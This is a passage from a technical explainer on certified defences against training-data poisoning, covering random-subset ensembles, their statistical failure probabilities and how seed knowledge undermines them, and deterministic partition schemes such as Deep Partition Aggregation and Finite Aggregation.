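The limit on unanimous votes also explains why certified accuracy in published graphs often falls gradually as r increases and then drops suddenly to zero. Cohen and colleagues traced the drop to the point where even a unanimous sample can't support a larger certificate. For the full MNIST test set with subsets of 100, that point is 393 modifications with 1,000 models. Part of the gap between 393 and the theoretical ceiling of 414 is due to the size of the ensemble rather than the defence itself.

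### When the algorithm abstains

Abstaining means the votes don't establish which class wins the ideal vote. In a two-class task with alpha = 0.001 and the class chosen in advance, the leading class needs 18 votes out of 20, 66 out of 100 or 550 out of 1,000 for the algorithm to certify anything. With 10,000 models, about 51.6% of the votes is enough. Nine models are too few even if they all agree, because nine fair coin flips all come up heads with probability 1/512, which is greater than 0.001.

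The ideal vote may have a comfortable margin even when the procedure abstains, because the sample can be too small to reveal it. An abstention therefore isn't evidence that an attacker could change the prediction. Cohen and colleagues measured abstention rates on ImageNet, using a test that only has to identify the winner of the vote. With alpha at 0.001, the test abstained on 12% of the photographs with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

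These rates come from ordinary photographs, and an attacker can make abstentions more common. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay just within the certified limit and push the vote close to a tie. The certificate guarantees that the top class still wins the ideal vote, but a finite sample is often not enough to confirm it. An attacker who poisons training data can do the same, so a defender who retrains on a poisoned dataset may get no answer for an input that had a valid certificate on the clean one.

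Certified accuracy counts an abstention as a failure, so even at r = 0, with no poisoned examples, it is lower than the ensemble's ordinary accuracy whenever some votes are close.

### Adding models after a close vote

With ordinary Clopper–Pearson bounds, it is a mistake to train another thousand models and try again when the votes fall just short of a certificate. The first attempt already used all of alpha, and a second adds another chance of failure. A defender who kept adding models until a certificate appeared would eventually get one through repeated attempts, even without a wide margin.

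*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) replaces the single bound with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − alpha. One version updates the bound whenever the number of samples reaches a power of two. The update after 2^k samples is allowed an error probability of alpha/(k(k + 1)), so the first three get a half, a sixth and a twelfth of alpha, and the total never exceeds alpha. The defender can check the votes after each update and stop once the result is good enough.

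This flexibility weakens the bound only slightly. After 1,024 samples, the update receives alpha/110, and the lower bound for a unanimous vote is 0.989, compared with 0.993 if the defender had fixed the number at 1,024 from the start. Voráček developed the method for noisy test images, where 100,000 samples per image is standard and ten may be enough to see that an image can't be certified. The statistics are the same when each sample is a newly trained model, and each sample avoided can save much more computation. Stopping early is harder with a shared ensemble, though, because training has to continue until the defender is satisfied with the results for the whole list of inputs.

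Voráček also shows that Clopper–Pearson bounds are more cautious than they need to be. With 100 samples and alpha = 0.001, the lower bound can never exceed 0.933. If the true share is higher than that, the bound cannot fail, so the defender gains nothing from the chance of failure that alpha allows. This happens because the vote count is a whole number from 0 to 100, which leaves only 101 possible bounds.

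His remedy adds one random number between 0 and 1 to the calculation, which fills in the gaps between those bounds and makes the failure probability exactly alpha. No other valid method produces tighter bounds on average. For 100 unanimous votes, a typical draw of 0.5 raises the bound from 0.933 to 0.940. The improvement is small, and recomputing the certificate with a different random number gives a slightly different answer. Training more models tightens the bound more and also makes the correction less important.

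### Current practice

An alpha of 0.001 has been usual since Cohen and colleagues' work on noisy images. The number of models depends mainly on how many the researchers have the computing resources to train. Jia and colleagues used 1,000 for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. In October 2026, Rose and Oprea kept alpha at 0.001 and divided it over classes and test inputs in the same way, but trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, where each model is a larger network.

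Training ten thousand models takes less computation than it may seem, because each one learns from very little data. With subsets of 100 digits, one pass over all the subsets covers a million examples, about as many as 17 passes over MNIST. Rose and Oprea trained their small networks in parallel to save time, but they still list the need for thousands of models as a limitation of their method.

The extra models are worth training when the vote is divided. If 60% of the models predict the right digit and 25% the runner-up, 1,000 models certify 56 modifications at the confidence required for the whole MNIST test set, and 10,000 certify 96. Using 100,000 models would raise the figure to only 109, and knowing the vote shares exactly would raise it to 115.

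## What the failure probability covers and what it leaves out

A certificate computed at alpha = 0.001 might guarantee that no change to 99 training examples will alter a prediction, with a small chance of error. That chance comes entirely from the defender's sampling. It stays below alpha only if the defender draws the subsets independently of the attack, doesn't pick the best of several draws, and lets each model learn only from its own subset.

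### What is random

The draw of the subsets and any randomness in training vary from one run of the certification algorithm to the next, while the training set and the test input stay fixed. Alpha limits how often a run produces a wrong bound on the vote shares. When the bounds are correct, the certificate is true, and all attacks of up to r changes fail against the ideal vote. An attacker who tries a thousand ways of changing 99 examples therefore doesn't get a thousand chances of 0.1% each.

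*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), which deals with noisy test images, describes alpha as the probability that an attack exists within the certified limit. That is correct before the defender draws the samples, but once a certificate has been issued, the probability that it is false may be higher than alpha. Suppose 49.9% of the ideal vote is for classifying an email as legitimate, and the defender chose in advance to test that class. With 1,000 models, the algorithm issues a certificate in less than 0.1% of runs, but every certificate it issues is false.

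Cohen and colleagues guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − alpha, the algorithm either abstains or returns a true certificate. Jia and colleagues describe their guarantee correctly in words, but their formula is conditional on the algorithm not abstaining, which is a stronger claim than the bounds support.

When a bound fails, the certified size is usually only slightly too large. For example, 1,000 unanimous votes certify 406 modifications. If the true share were 98%, the correct size would be 391, and a set of 1,000 votes would be unanimous about once in 600 million times. The probability of a serious error is therefore much lower than alpha.

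Alpha does not cover missed certificates, where the prediction is safe but the ensemble abstains. Voráček treats these as a separate error with its own probability, beta, which the defender can reduce by taking more samples. For example, if 55% of the ideal vote goes to the top class, the prediction is safe against 30 modifications, but an ensemble of 1,000 models will abstain about half the time.

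If all the models start from the same initial weights, those weights are part of the training procedure, and the certificate applies only to an ideal vote of models that start from them. If each model starts from fresh random weights, the certificate applies to an ideal vote that also averages over the initial weights.

### One input, a whole test set and repeated training

Cohen and colleagues applied a failure probability of alpha = 0.001 to each image separately. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, this allows up to ten false certificates on average. They therefore call their results "approximate" certified accuracy, and found that correcting for the false certificates made a negligible difference when alpha was small.

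When each image has its own random noise, the errors are independent. Even if each of 10,000 certificates had the full 0.1% chance of being false, the chance of more than 20 false ones would be below 0.2%. In the poisoning setting, errors tend to cluster because all the inputs share one set of models. The average number of false certificates is still at most ten, but there could be a 1% chance of a thousand and a 99% chance of none.

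Jia and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing alpha among the test inputs. Their certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST at r = 100 therefore holds for the whole test set with 99.9% confidence. In other papers, "99.9% confidence" may apply only to each input separately, so it helps to check which meaning a published certificate uses.

Neither version covers later training runs. A spam filter that retrains every day for three years makes 1,095 draws. If each run has its own alpha of 0.001, the chance that at least one of them produces a false certificate could be as high as 67%. A defender who wants a guarantee for the whole period has to divide alpha among the runs as well.

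### The vote that users get

Rose and Oprea define the ideal vote as an average over sampling and training, so it has no randomness. But users get the vote of a finite ensemble, and if the defender retrains on poisoned data, the new ensemble has its own sampling error.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* that a certificate is only meaningful for reproducible predictions. Otherwise, two runs on the same data may give different answers without any attack. This objection doesn't affect the proof about the ideal vote, but it applies to the system people use.

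The difference matters most for attacks close to the certified size. Suppose 70% of the ideal vote is for classifying an email as legitimate and the rest is for spam. With n = 60,000 and s = 100, no attack of up to 133 modifications can change the outcome of the ideal vote. The table shows the worst case for attacks up to that size when the defender retrains 1,000 models on the poisoned data with a fresh draw.

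| Modified examples | Ideal share left for "legitimate" | Chance of a wrong or tied vote | Chance that a tested vote abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 50 | 62.0% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 100 | 54.6% | 0.2% | 65% |
| 120 | 51.9% | 13% | 98% |
| 133 | 50.1% | 49% | 99.9% |

The certificate is true in every row because "legitimate" still wins the ideal vote, but after 133 modifications the ensemble's answer is little better than a coin toss.

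To address this, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure tests the vote before answering. It takes the two classes with the most votes and calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if both classes were equally probable. If that probability is at most alpha, the procedure returns the leading class. Otherwise, it abstains. With two classes and 1,000 models, the leader needs at least 553 votes. The procedure returns a class other than the ideal winner with probability at most alpha, whether the data is clean or poisoned.

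This replaces most of the wrong answers with abstentions, as the last column shows. That may be acceptable for a filter that can pass doubtful messages to a person, but the attacker can still deny service to a system that must always answer.

To reduce the abstentions, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying that the top class will keep a lead of a certain size, not just stay ahead. For random subsets, the margin must then exceed 2q plus a reserve, where q is the hit probability. A reserve of 0.2 guarantees that the top class keeps at least 60% of a two-class vote, and a vote of 1,000 new models will then pass the test about 99.9% of the time. This reserve lowers the certified size from 133 modifications to 63 if the defender knows the ideal vote exactly, and from 99 to 32 if the defender has to estimate it from 700 votes out of 1,000.

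Published figures for certified accuracy don't include this reserve. They describe the ideal vote, and according to Chen and colleagues' 2022 paper, researchers usually compute them on clean data. An ensemble retrained on poisoned data could be less accurate and could abstain on many more inputs.

### When the data are already poisoned

A defender can avoid the retraining problem by certifying the models that users will actually get, trained on the data as received. Jia and colleagues measure the distance between two datasets D and D′ as

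max(|D|, |D′|) − |D ∩ D′|,

the larger of the two sizes minus the number of examples they share. Swapping D and D′ makes no difference, which is why a certificate computed on poisoned data also covers the clean data, provided that the attacker made at most r changes.

Suppose the received data give a certified size of 99 for an email, and the attacker has already changed 40 examples. The algorithm certifies the finite ensemble's answer, so with probability at least 1 − alpha, users get the answer the ideal vote would have given on clean data. The certificate also covers up to 99 further changes to the received data, regardless of how many the attacker has already made, although a retrained ensemble would have its own sampling error.

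The symmetry needs an adjustment when the defender can rule out some kinds of attack. If the attacker can only insert messages, recovering the clean data from the received data means deleting those messages, so the deletion formula applies. With 60,000 received messages, subsets of 100 and a margin of 0.9, the certificate covers 1,365 insertions already in the data but only 386 future ones.

None of this helps if the attacker has made more changes than the certified size. Suppose an attacker modifies 900 of 60,000 examples. About 78% of the 100-example subsets then contain at least one modified example, and in the worst case all the models trained on those subsets vote for the attacker's class. With 779 of 1,000 votes for that class, the algorithm would certify the attacker's answer against about 160 changes. This certificate is true, and it implies that repairing 160 of the poisoned examples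 would not correct the prediction.

The defender can't distinguish this case from a sound prediction by looking at the votes alone. They need some other reason to believe that the attacker made at most r changes, such as a limit on how many examples each contributor can supply.

### An attacker who knows the draw

Computers usually generate random subsets from a seed, a number that determines the whole sequence of draws. Anyone who knows the seed, the sampling code and the size of the training set can work out which examples each model will receive.

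With N = 1,000 models, s = 100 and n = 60,000, the defender makes 100,000 draws, so each example appears in about 1.7 subsets on average. But about 19% of the examples appear in no subset, while around a hundred appear in seven or more.

An attacker who chooses 100 examples to modify without knowing the draw reaches about 154 of the 1,000 models. An attacker who knows the seed can choose the 100 examples that appear most often. These appear about 730 times in total, but some models train on more than one of them, so they reach around 520 models. Choosing examples that overlap less raises the figure to roughly 600.

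This is enough to control the vote. An email on which all 1,000 models agreed was certified against 406 modifications, but about 80 well-chosen ones can now reach more than half of the models. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard (Chen et al., 2022), but an attacker only needs one that is small enough. Repeatedly picking the example that reaches the most new models works well.

The ideal vote is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on any particular seed. If all possible models called the email legitimate before, at least 84% still do after 100 modifications. But the statistical argument that links the finite ensemble to the ideal vote no longer works, because it assumes the dataset was chosen independently of the draw, and here the attacker has tailored the dataset to the draw. If the 600 models the attacker reaches all vote "spam" and the defender then runs the certification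 algorithm on the poisoned data, it will certify "spam" against about 30 further changes. Alpha doesn't limit the chance of this false certificate, because the attacker produced it deliberately.

Chen and colleagues' 2022 experiments show how much depends on this assumption. They trained 100 models, each on 600 examples drawn from the 60,000 training images of clothing in Fashion-MNIST. Ten examples chosen without knowledge of the draw would reach about 10% of the models. For an attack budget of ten, Jia and colleagues' probabilistic method certified 6,808 of the 10,000 test predictions. An exact certificate for the subsets actually drawn, which holds even if the attacker knows them, certified none. At a budget of five, the exact certificate did slightly better, with 7,548 predictions against 7,169, because it needs no allowance for estimation error. If the attacker might know the seed, the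 probabilistic method's higher count at a budget of ten is therefore no reason to prefer it.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) also says that a certificate loses its justification when the attacker knows a fixed seed. In its experiments on noisy images, though, attackers who knew the noise succeeded about as often as those who didn't, provided that the defence used at least five noisy copies. This is weak reassurance about poisoning, because every noisy copy comes from the one image that the attacker alters, whereas a poisoner who knows the seed can choose which models the poison reaches.

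An attacker might also tamper with the random number generator. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* examines this threat for noisy images, where a manipulated generator can make certified limits look larger or smaller than they should be. The paper notes that such an attack has happened before, although the access it requires may seem unrealistic. For random subsets, a biased generator could select poisoned examples more often than the hit probability allows.

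The simplest protection is to close the dataset and then draw the seed from a secure source. The attacker may learn the seed afterwards without weakening the certificate, as long as the data can no longer change. A default seed in published code gives no protection, because an attacker can read it before submitting data. A defender who retrains on new data needs a new seed each time.

### Drawing again until the result looks better

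If a defender tries several seeds and keeps the largest certificate, the chance of failure can exceed alpha. Each new run adds a chance of failure, as adding models after a close vote does, and choosing the largest certificate favours runs whose bounds were too optimistic. With alpha at 0.001, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent runs produces a wrong bound can be as high as about 10%.

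A researcher can understate the failure probability without meaning to. For example, they might compare ten subset sizes on the same test set and report the one with the highest certified accuracy. If each comparison used the full alpha, the reported result has a failure probability of up to ten times alpha. To avoid this, the researcher can choose the subset size on separate validation inputs and then certify the test set once with new models. Dividing alpha by the number of planned comparisons also works and has little downside.

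Repeated draws cause an error if the defender discards the less favourable votes, but they are harmless if the defender uses all of them. For example, ten runs of 1,000 models, planned in advance, make a valid ensemble of 10,000.

An outsider who sees only the final certificate can't tell how many draws came before it. The defender can let outsiders check this by announcing the settings and then taking the seed from a public source of randomness, such as a lottery result published after the dataset closes. The defender then can't secretly try other seeds, and the attacker learns the seed too late to use it.

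### Steps that every model shares

The hit probability accounts only for the models whose subsets contain a changed example. It is valid only if all the other models stay exactly as they were. Any step that uses the whole training set before the subsets are drawn can change those models too.

Levine and Feizi found an example in code they had adapted for their own defence. The code trained each network on a small subset of images but scaled their brightness with constants calculated from the full training set, so changing one image would alter the constants and therefore the input to every network. They called the error minor and corrected it by calculating the constants separately for each subset.

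For photographs, the effect is tiny. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, changing one of 60,000 images can move the average value of a pixel by at most about 0.004. But the proof requires untouched models to be identical, and even a change that small can alter a close prediction. With other kinds of data, the effect can be large. If a spam filter divides the length of each message by the length of the longest one, a single enormous message can make all the others look almost equally short. That one insertion then affects every model, so no margin is wide enough for a certificate.

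A feature extractor trained on the full dataset causes the same problem on a larger scale. The reason to use one is that small subsets contain too little data to learn good features. Levine and Feizi trained one on all the CIFAR-10 images without their labels, then trained 50 classifiers on separate portions of the labels. The average accuracy of a single classifier rose from 56% to 89%. Their certificate is sound because it covers only attacks that change labels, and the extractor doesn't use labels. If the attacker could also change the images, a single poisoned image might affect all 50 classifiers through the shared features.

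The ImageNet network that Jia and colleagues used doesn't open this route, because it learned from separate data.

Less obvious steps can also carry information from a poisoned example to every model, such as building a vocabulary from all the messages, calculating class weights from the full set of labels, or tuning a learning rate on the full dataset. Steps that treat each example separately, such as resizing an image or dividing its pixel values by 255, are safe. Random changes to the images during training are also safe if they depend only on the subset and on fresh random numbers.

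Some forms of data cleaning fall between these cases. For example, if a filter removes every message that appears more than once, an attacker can delete a clean message by inserting a copy of it. When one change to the raw data can alter at most m examples after cleaning, a certificate for r changes to the cleaned data covers r/m changes to the raw data, rounded down. There is no such simple conversion for a filter that removes outliers by their distance from the overall average, because one extreme example can shift the average and change the filter's result for many others.

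The most reliable solution is to run all such steps separately inside each subset, as part of training the base classifier. The certificate then covers them, because the proof holds for any training procedure. With only 100 examples per subset, the constants and vocabularies will be cruder, which may reduce accuracy and narrow the vote margin. The alternative is to set them in advance from data the attacker can't alter.

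## Replacing random subsets with fixed, disjoint ones

Randomized ablation needs a failure probability because there are too many possible subsets to train a model on each, so the vote has to be estimated from a random sample. Levine and Feizi avoided this with Deep Partition Aggregation (ICLR 2021), which divides the training set into k disjoint parts, trains one model on each and counts the votes. Those k models are the whole ensemble, so the vote does not need to be estimated and the certificate is exact.

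### From hash to vote

The method uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a whole number and always gives the same number for the same data.

1. Fix the number of parts k, the hash function and a deterministic training procedure.
2. Compute the hash of each training example and divide it by k. The remainder is the number of the part that the example belongs to.
3. Train one base classifier on each part.
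4. For each test input, return the class with the most votes. If there is a tie, return whichever class comes first in a fixed list.

For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as the hash. If the pixel values of a handwritten digit add up to 26,431 and k is 1,200, the remainder is 31 and the image goes into part 31. The hash values should cover a range much larger than k, so that the parts are roughly equal in size.

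The scheme is a form of randomized ablation with only k possible subsets. If a defender picked one part at random and trained a model on it, the probability p_j that the model predicts class j would equal that class's share of the k votes, so counting the votes gives p_j exactly. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats the partition this way to combine it with random noise on the test input.

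### Half the gap between the top two classes

Let v_j be the number of models that predict class j for some input. Levine and Feizi proved that the certified size is at least

(v_top − max(v_j + t_j)) / 2, rounded down.

The maximum covers every class except the top one. The term t_j is 1 if class j would win a tie against the top class and 0 otherwise.

To prove the guarantee, suppose an attacker makes a total of r insertions and deletions. A part changes only if one of those r examples belongs to it, so at least k − r parts stay the same. Training is deterministic, so the models for those parts and their votes also stay the same. At most r votes can change, so the top class loses at most r votes and any other class gains at most r. The top class therefore still wins if it led every other class by at least 2r votes, or by at least 2r + 1 where the other class would win a tie.

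Suppose 700 of 1,200 models classify an email as legitimate and 500 classify it as spam. An attacker who switches 100 votes produces a tie at 600 each. The certified size is 100 if ties go to "legitimate" and 99 if they go to "spam".

A defender can certify a million emails without weakening any of the certificates, because there is no alpha to divide among the inputs. The chance of error also doesn't accumulate with daily retraining.

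### What has to stay fixed

The proof assumes that each insertion or deletion affects only one part, and that a model changes only if its part changes. An implementation can easily violate either assumption.

The part that an example belongs to must depend only on the example itself. Suppose an email provider assigns messages to parts by their position in a file, with the first going to part 1, the second to part 2 and so on. An attacker who inserts one message at the top shifts all the others by one, and every model changes. Shuffling the file with a fixed seed and cutting it into k pieces fails too, because the shuffled order depends on the number of messages. The defender also has to fix k in advance, since a rule such as "one part for every 50 messages" would let a single insertion change k and reassign almost everything.

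*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general rule. The assignment may use data the attacker can't alter, but it must not depend on any other item the attacker could change. For instance, if the provider's server stamps a permanent serial number on each message, the provider can hash that number instead of the text.

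The hash function doesn't have to be secret. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, note that some researchers wrongly assumed attackers could easily direct poison to a particular model by adjusting the pixel sum. They suggest multiplying each pixel by a fixed random weight before adding, which makes the hash harder to manipulate. But the certificate would hold even if the attacker fully controlled where each example went, because the proof already allows for r changes landing in r different parts chosen by the attacker. This is an advantage over random subsets, where an attacker who learns the seed before the data are final can defeat the certificate. Sending many copies of the same message is also a poor attack on a content-based partition, because identical copies all go to the same part and reach only one model.

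Neural networks learn from examples in small batches, so training on the same examples in a different order can produce a different model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part by their pixel values before training. Wang and Feizi sort by hash value, which is faster.

Training also uses random numbers, for example to set the initial weights or to crop images, so each model needs a fixed seed. Levine and Feizi seed each model with the number of its part. When all the models shared one seed, they tended to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they all cropped their few images in the same way. Separate seeds made the most difference in a variant for label attacks on MNIST with 3,000 parts, where they raised the accuracy of the vote from 91.6% to 93.9%, even though the individual models were slightly less accurate.

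Training can be nondeterministic even with fixed seeds. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for the software library that Levine and Feizi used, identical seeds can give different results on different releases or platforms, or on a CPU and a GPU. Some GPU operations can vary even between runs on the same machine. PyTorch has a setting that selects deterministic versions of these operations, which are usually slower, and stops with an error where none exists. Without this setting, a model retrained on an untouched part could change its vote, and the number of changed votes could exceed r.

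### How much the certificate loses

Levine and Feizi compared fixed parts with random subsets for an attacker who changes ("flips") the labels of some examples but not their images. They took 60,000 training images, 50 labels per model and 200 flipped labels. A random subset of 50 contains at least one flipped label with probability 0.154. Dividing the images into parts of 50 gives 1,200 parts, and 200 flips can affect at most 200 of them, a share of 0.167. This requires a hash that ignores the label, so that a relabelled image stays in the same part. The prediction is safe if the vote margin exceeds 0.308 with random subsets, or is at least about 0.333 with fixed parts.

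The figure of 0.167 is also a union bound, calculated as if each flip reached a different part. An attacker can ensure this when the parts are fixed by choosing labels from different parts. With random subsets, some flips inevitably fall into the same subset and are partly wasted. In the earlier example of ten messages drawn in pairs, two changed messages reach 17 of the 45 possible pairs, or 0.38. If the defender instead splits the messages into five fixed pairs, the attacker can reach two of them, or 0.4.

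Switching to fixed parts loses little in the MNIST-sized example because only about 1.2% of random subsets contain two or more of the 200 flipped labels. The loss grows roughly with the square of r/k, so it matters more for larger attacks. With 600 flips, a random subset has a 0.395 probability of containing a flipped label, but the attacker can reach half of the fixed parts.

For this reason, fixed parts fall furthest behind random subsets on inputs where the models nearly all agree. At a margin of 0.2, the ideal vote over random subsets survives 126 label flips and the fixed parts survive 120. At a margin of 0.8, the figures are 609 and 480, and for a unanimous vote, 825 and 600. The figures for random subsets apply when the defender knows the ideal vote exactly, so a comparison with equal amounts of training must also account for estimation error.

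Levine and Feizi concluded that removing the randomness has little effect on certified accuracy, but they compared the two schemes only for label flips. Fixed parts compare less favourably with random subsets under other attacks. The table applies both schemes' formulas to 200 changes, again with 60,000 examples, random subsets of 50 examples and 1,200 fixed parts.

| Attack | Margin required, random subsets | Margin required, fixed parts |
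|---|---|---|
| 200 flipped labels | 0.308 | 0.333 |
| 200 deletions | 0.154 | 0.333 |
| 200 insertions | 0.181 | 0.333 |
| 200 examples with altered content | 0.308 | 0.667 |

With random subsets, a deletion only removes votes and an insertion dilutes the votes of both classes, so both require a smaller margin than a modification does. Fixed parts lack this advantage because a part that loses an example still has a model, which may switch its vote to the rival class, and an attacker who inserts examples can target the parts that voted for the winning class.

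Altering an example's content is the worst case because it changes the hash, which usually moves the example from one part to another and so changes two models. Levine and Feizi therefore count a modification as two changes. Hashing a permanent serial number instead, as in the email example, would keep the altered message in its original part and bring the required margin back down to 0.333.

### No certificate above k/2

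Each insertion or deletion can switch one vote, so in the worst case k/2 changes can erase a unanimous winner's lead. The certified size therefore cannot exceed k/2, which is 600 changes with 1,200 parts and 25 with 50 parts.

Random subsets have a similar limit, but they let the defender choose the number of models and the size of the subsets separately. In a partition, k determines both, so doubling the limit doubles the number of models and halves the data each one gets. To certify even one prediction against 250 inserted documents, a defender needs at least 500 parts, which leaves each model with an average of 0.2% of the data.

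Partitioning the training data can greatly reduce accuracy on difficult tasks. Wang and Feizi tested it on a version of ImageNet with 1.28 million images, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, in 1,000 classes. A single network trained on everything was right 52.5% of the time. With three parts, which can certify one change at most, accuracy fell to 35.9%. With 16 parts and a limit of eight changes, it fell to 18.3%. Wang and Feizi used narrower networks for the smaller parts, and all 16 took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for the single network. Classifying new images took several times as long, because every model has to process each image.

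Small datasets run out of labels much sooner. Gosch and colleagues tried a plain partition on Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, where the task is to assign papers to seven subjects. Accuracy fell from 79% without a partition to about 40% with 80 parts. With 281 parts, each model had only four labelled papers on average, less than one per subject. They then had each model generate extra labels from its own part, which doesn't open a new route for poison because no information passes between parts.

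The k/2 limit comes from the assumption that one change is enough to control a model. Wang and Feizi's experiments show how pessimistic this can be. They added a black square and a false label to 32 ImageNet training pictures, so that any picture with the square would be assigned to a class of the attacker's choice. The attack worked on 70% of test pictures against a single network and on 54% against a vote of three. The vote gave this modest improvement even though 32 changes are far more than the one that the proof covers for three parts.

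A defender who can calculate how much poison each model withstands can certify more than k/2 changes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) did this for label flips and a type of very wide network whose training can be analysed exactly. On CIFAR-10, it certified a median of 219 flips with ten parts, where vote counts alone could certify at most five. Other deterministic schemes still use vote counts but arrange the data differently. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), for example, uses overlapping subsets.

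*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs m clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence can tolerate poisoning of much more than 1/m of the training set. The paper proves this for some simplified tasks. If it holds generally, a partition-based defence is within a constant factor of the best possible, provided that its base classifiers learn as efficiently as possible. The way to tolerate more poison would then be to find models that need less data.

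### Results in 2021 and since

Levine and Feizi reported a median certified size for MNIST of 448 with 1,200 parts and 509 with 3,000 parts. The extra parts raised the theoretical limit by 900 changes but the median by only 61, because the smaller parts also narrowed the vote margins.

On CIFAR-10, the best median was nine insertions or deletions, achieved with 50 parts. This corresponds to only four modified images in a training set of 50,000. The method did better on 39,209 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes, where 50 parts gave a median of 20 and an accuracy of 89.2%. Evening out the lighting in each image beforehand raised the median to 23, close to the limit of 25.

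Based on Levine and Feizi's figures, training on one GPU takes about six and a half hours for the 1,200 MNIST models and 75 minutes for the 50 CIFAR-10 models. A defender with more GPUs can train the models in parallel.

These were the first certificates against general poisoning, and better training has since improved on them. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* describes experiments with more varied image augmentation (training on altered copies of each picture). The base classifiers on CIFAR-10 then needed only half as much data to reach the same accuracy, so the defender could use twice as many parts. At similar certified accuracy, the vote could withstand attacks roughly twice as large on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as large on the traffic signs. The new models also trained for three to five times as many passes over their data, so augmentation may not explain the whole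 gain.

### When only the labels can change

Levine and Feizi trained the feature extractor on unlabelled images for a variant that defends against attackers who can change labels but not images. Every model shares the extractor, and the defender divides only the labels into parts. The defender can also sort the images and deal them out in turn, which makes the parts equal in size. This is safe because label flips don't affect the order, but it would be unsafe if the attacker could insert images. On MNIST with 3,000 parts, the median certified size was 645 label flips, compared with 606 when a hash assigned the images. On CIFAR-10, the variant certified a median of 392 flips with 1,000 parts and an accuracy of 89.0%. An earlier method that added random noise to the labels had reached 175.

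The variant remains a strong baseline for label attacks. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) compares it on MNIST with a newer method that computes its guarantees in seconds. The variant gave stronger guarantees in every test, but its 3,000 models need about 20 hours, according to the paper.

The most extreme result came from distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s. Levine and Feizi first sorted the 13,007 training images into two clusters without using labels, then gave each model a single labelled image. The labels were needed only to determine which cluster contained the 1s, and a majority of them was enough. The vote classified 95.5% of the test images correctly, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the training labels.

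## Other routes to an exact guarantee

Deep Partition Aggregation gives an exact guarantee because the defender counts every vote and knows how many votes one changed example can affect. Disjoint subsets are the simplest way to meet both conditions, but the defender can also let the subsets overlap according to a fixed rule, count the votes in two rounds, or work out the worst attack on random subsets that are already drawn. For some simple models, the defender can calculate a bound on the ideal vote without training an ensemble.

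### Subsets that overlap by a fixed rule

With disjoint parts, an attacker can place every change in a part whose model votes for the winner, so each change cuts the winner's lead by two votes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* proposes Finite Aggregation, which makes this harder by giving each example to several models. One change then reaches a fixed group of models, some of which may not have voted for the winner.

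1. Choose the numbers k and d, and hash every training example into one of k × d small buckets.
2. Copy each bucket into d of k × d subsets, following a fixed rule that puts exactly d buckets in each subset.
3. Train one model on each subset with a deterministic procedure, and return the class with the most votes.

Each model still learns from about 1/k of the data, as in a partition with k parts, but there are d times as many models to train. With d = 1, the method is the same as Deep Partition Aggregation.

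The paper illustrates the benefit with a picture of a cat. Six models trained on disjoint parts of the data give three votes to "cat" and one each to "dog", "deer" and "bird". A single poisoned example can turn a cat vote into a dog vote and produce a tie at two each. With d = 2 there are twelve models, and each bucket feeds two neighbouring models. Suppose the models vote in the same proportions, with six votes for "cat" and two for each of the others, and no two neighbours both vote for "cat". One poisoned example can then affect only one cat vote and one other vote. If both switch to "dog", "cat" still wins by five to four.

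To certify a prediction, the defender gives every bucket a weight for each rival class. Each of the bucket's d models adds 2 to the weight if it votes for the winner, 1 if it votes for a third class and 0 if it votes for the rival. The prediction is safe against r insertions or deletions if, for every rival, the r largest weights add up to no more than the winner's lead, or one less than the lead if the rival would win a tie. In the cat example, the largest weight is 3 and the lead is 4, so one insertion or deletion cannot change the prediction. The sum counts a model twice if it trains on two poisoned buckets, so the vote may survive somewhat larger attacks than the certificate covers.

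Certificates for random subsets use only the vote shares, and Jia and colleagues proved that theirs is the best possible with only that information. Finite Aggregation can do better because the defender also knows which models share data and how each one voted. The two approaches are still closely related, because Finite Aggregation would become the binomial selection scheme if d grew without limit and the assignment were random.

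The gains are modest. With d = 32, certified accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.2% on MNIST at r = 300, and from 46.4% to 50.3% on CIFAR-10 at r = 10. The certified size increased for about 58% of MNIST test images, by an average of 18 examples, and for 38% of CIFAR-10 test images, by an average of slightly more than one. The MNIST result required 38,400 networks instead of 1,200.

The advantage disappears for very large attacks. The only predictions that survive them have nearly unanimous votes, in which almost every bucket has the full weight of 2d. The certified size still can't exceed k/2.

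### Several hash functions in turn

In a partition, the number of models determines how much data each one gets. Hash bagging, which Chen and colleagues proposed in their 2022 paper on collective robustness, lets the defender choose the number of models, N, and the amount of data per model, s, separately. Let g be n/s, rounded down, where n is the size of the training set. A first hash function divides the training set into g parts, and the defender trains one model on each. If the defender wants more than g models, a second hash function divides the same data into g different parts, and so on until there are N subsets.

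Suppose there are six training examples and the defender wants three models, each trained on about three examples. The first hash function gives each example a number. The examples with even numbers are used to train one model, and those with odd numbers are used to train another. The second hash function gives the examples new numbers, and the examples whose new numbers are even are used to train the third model.

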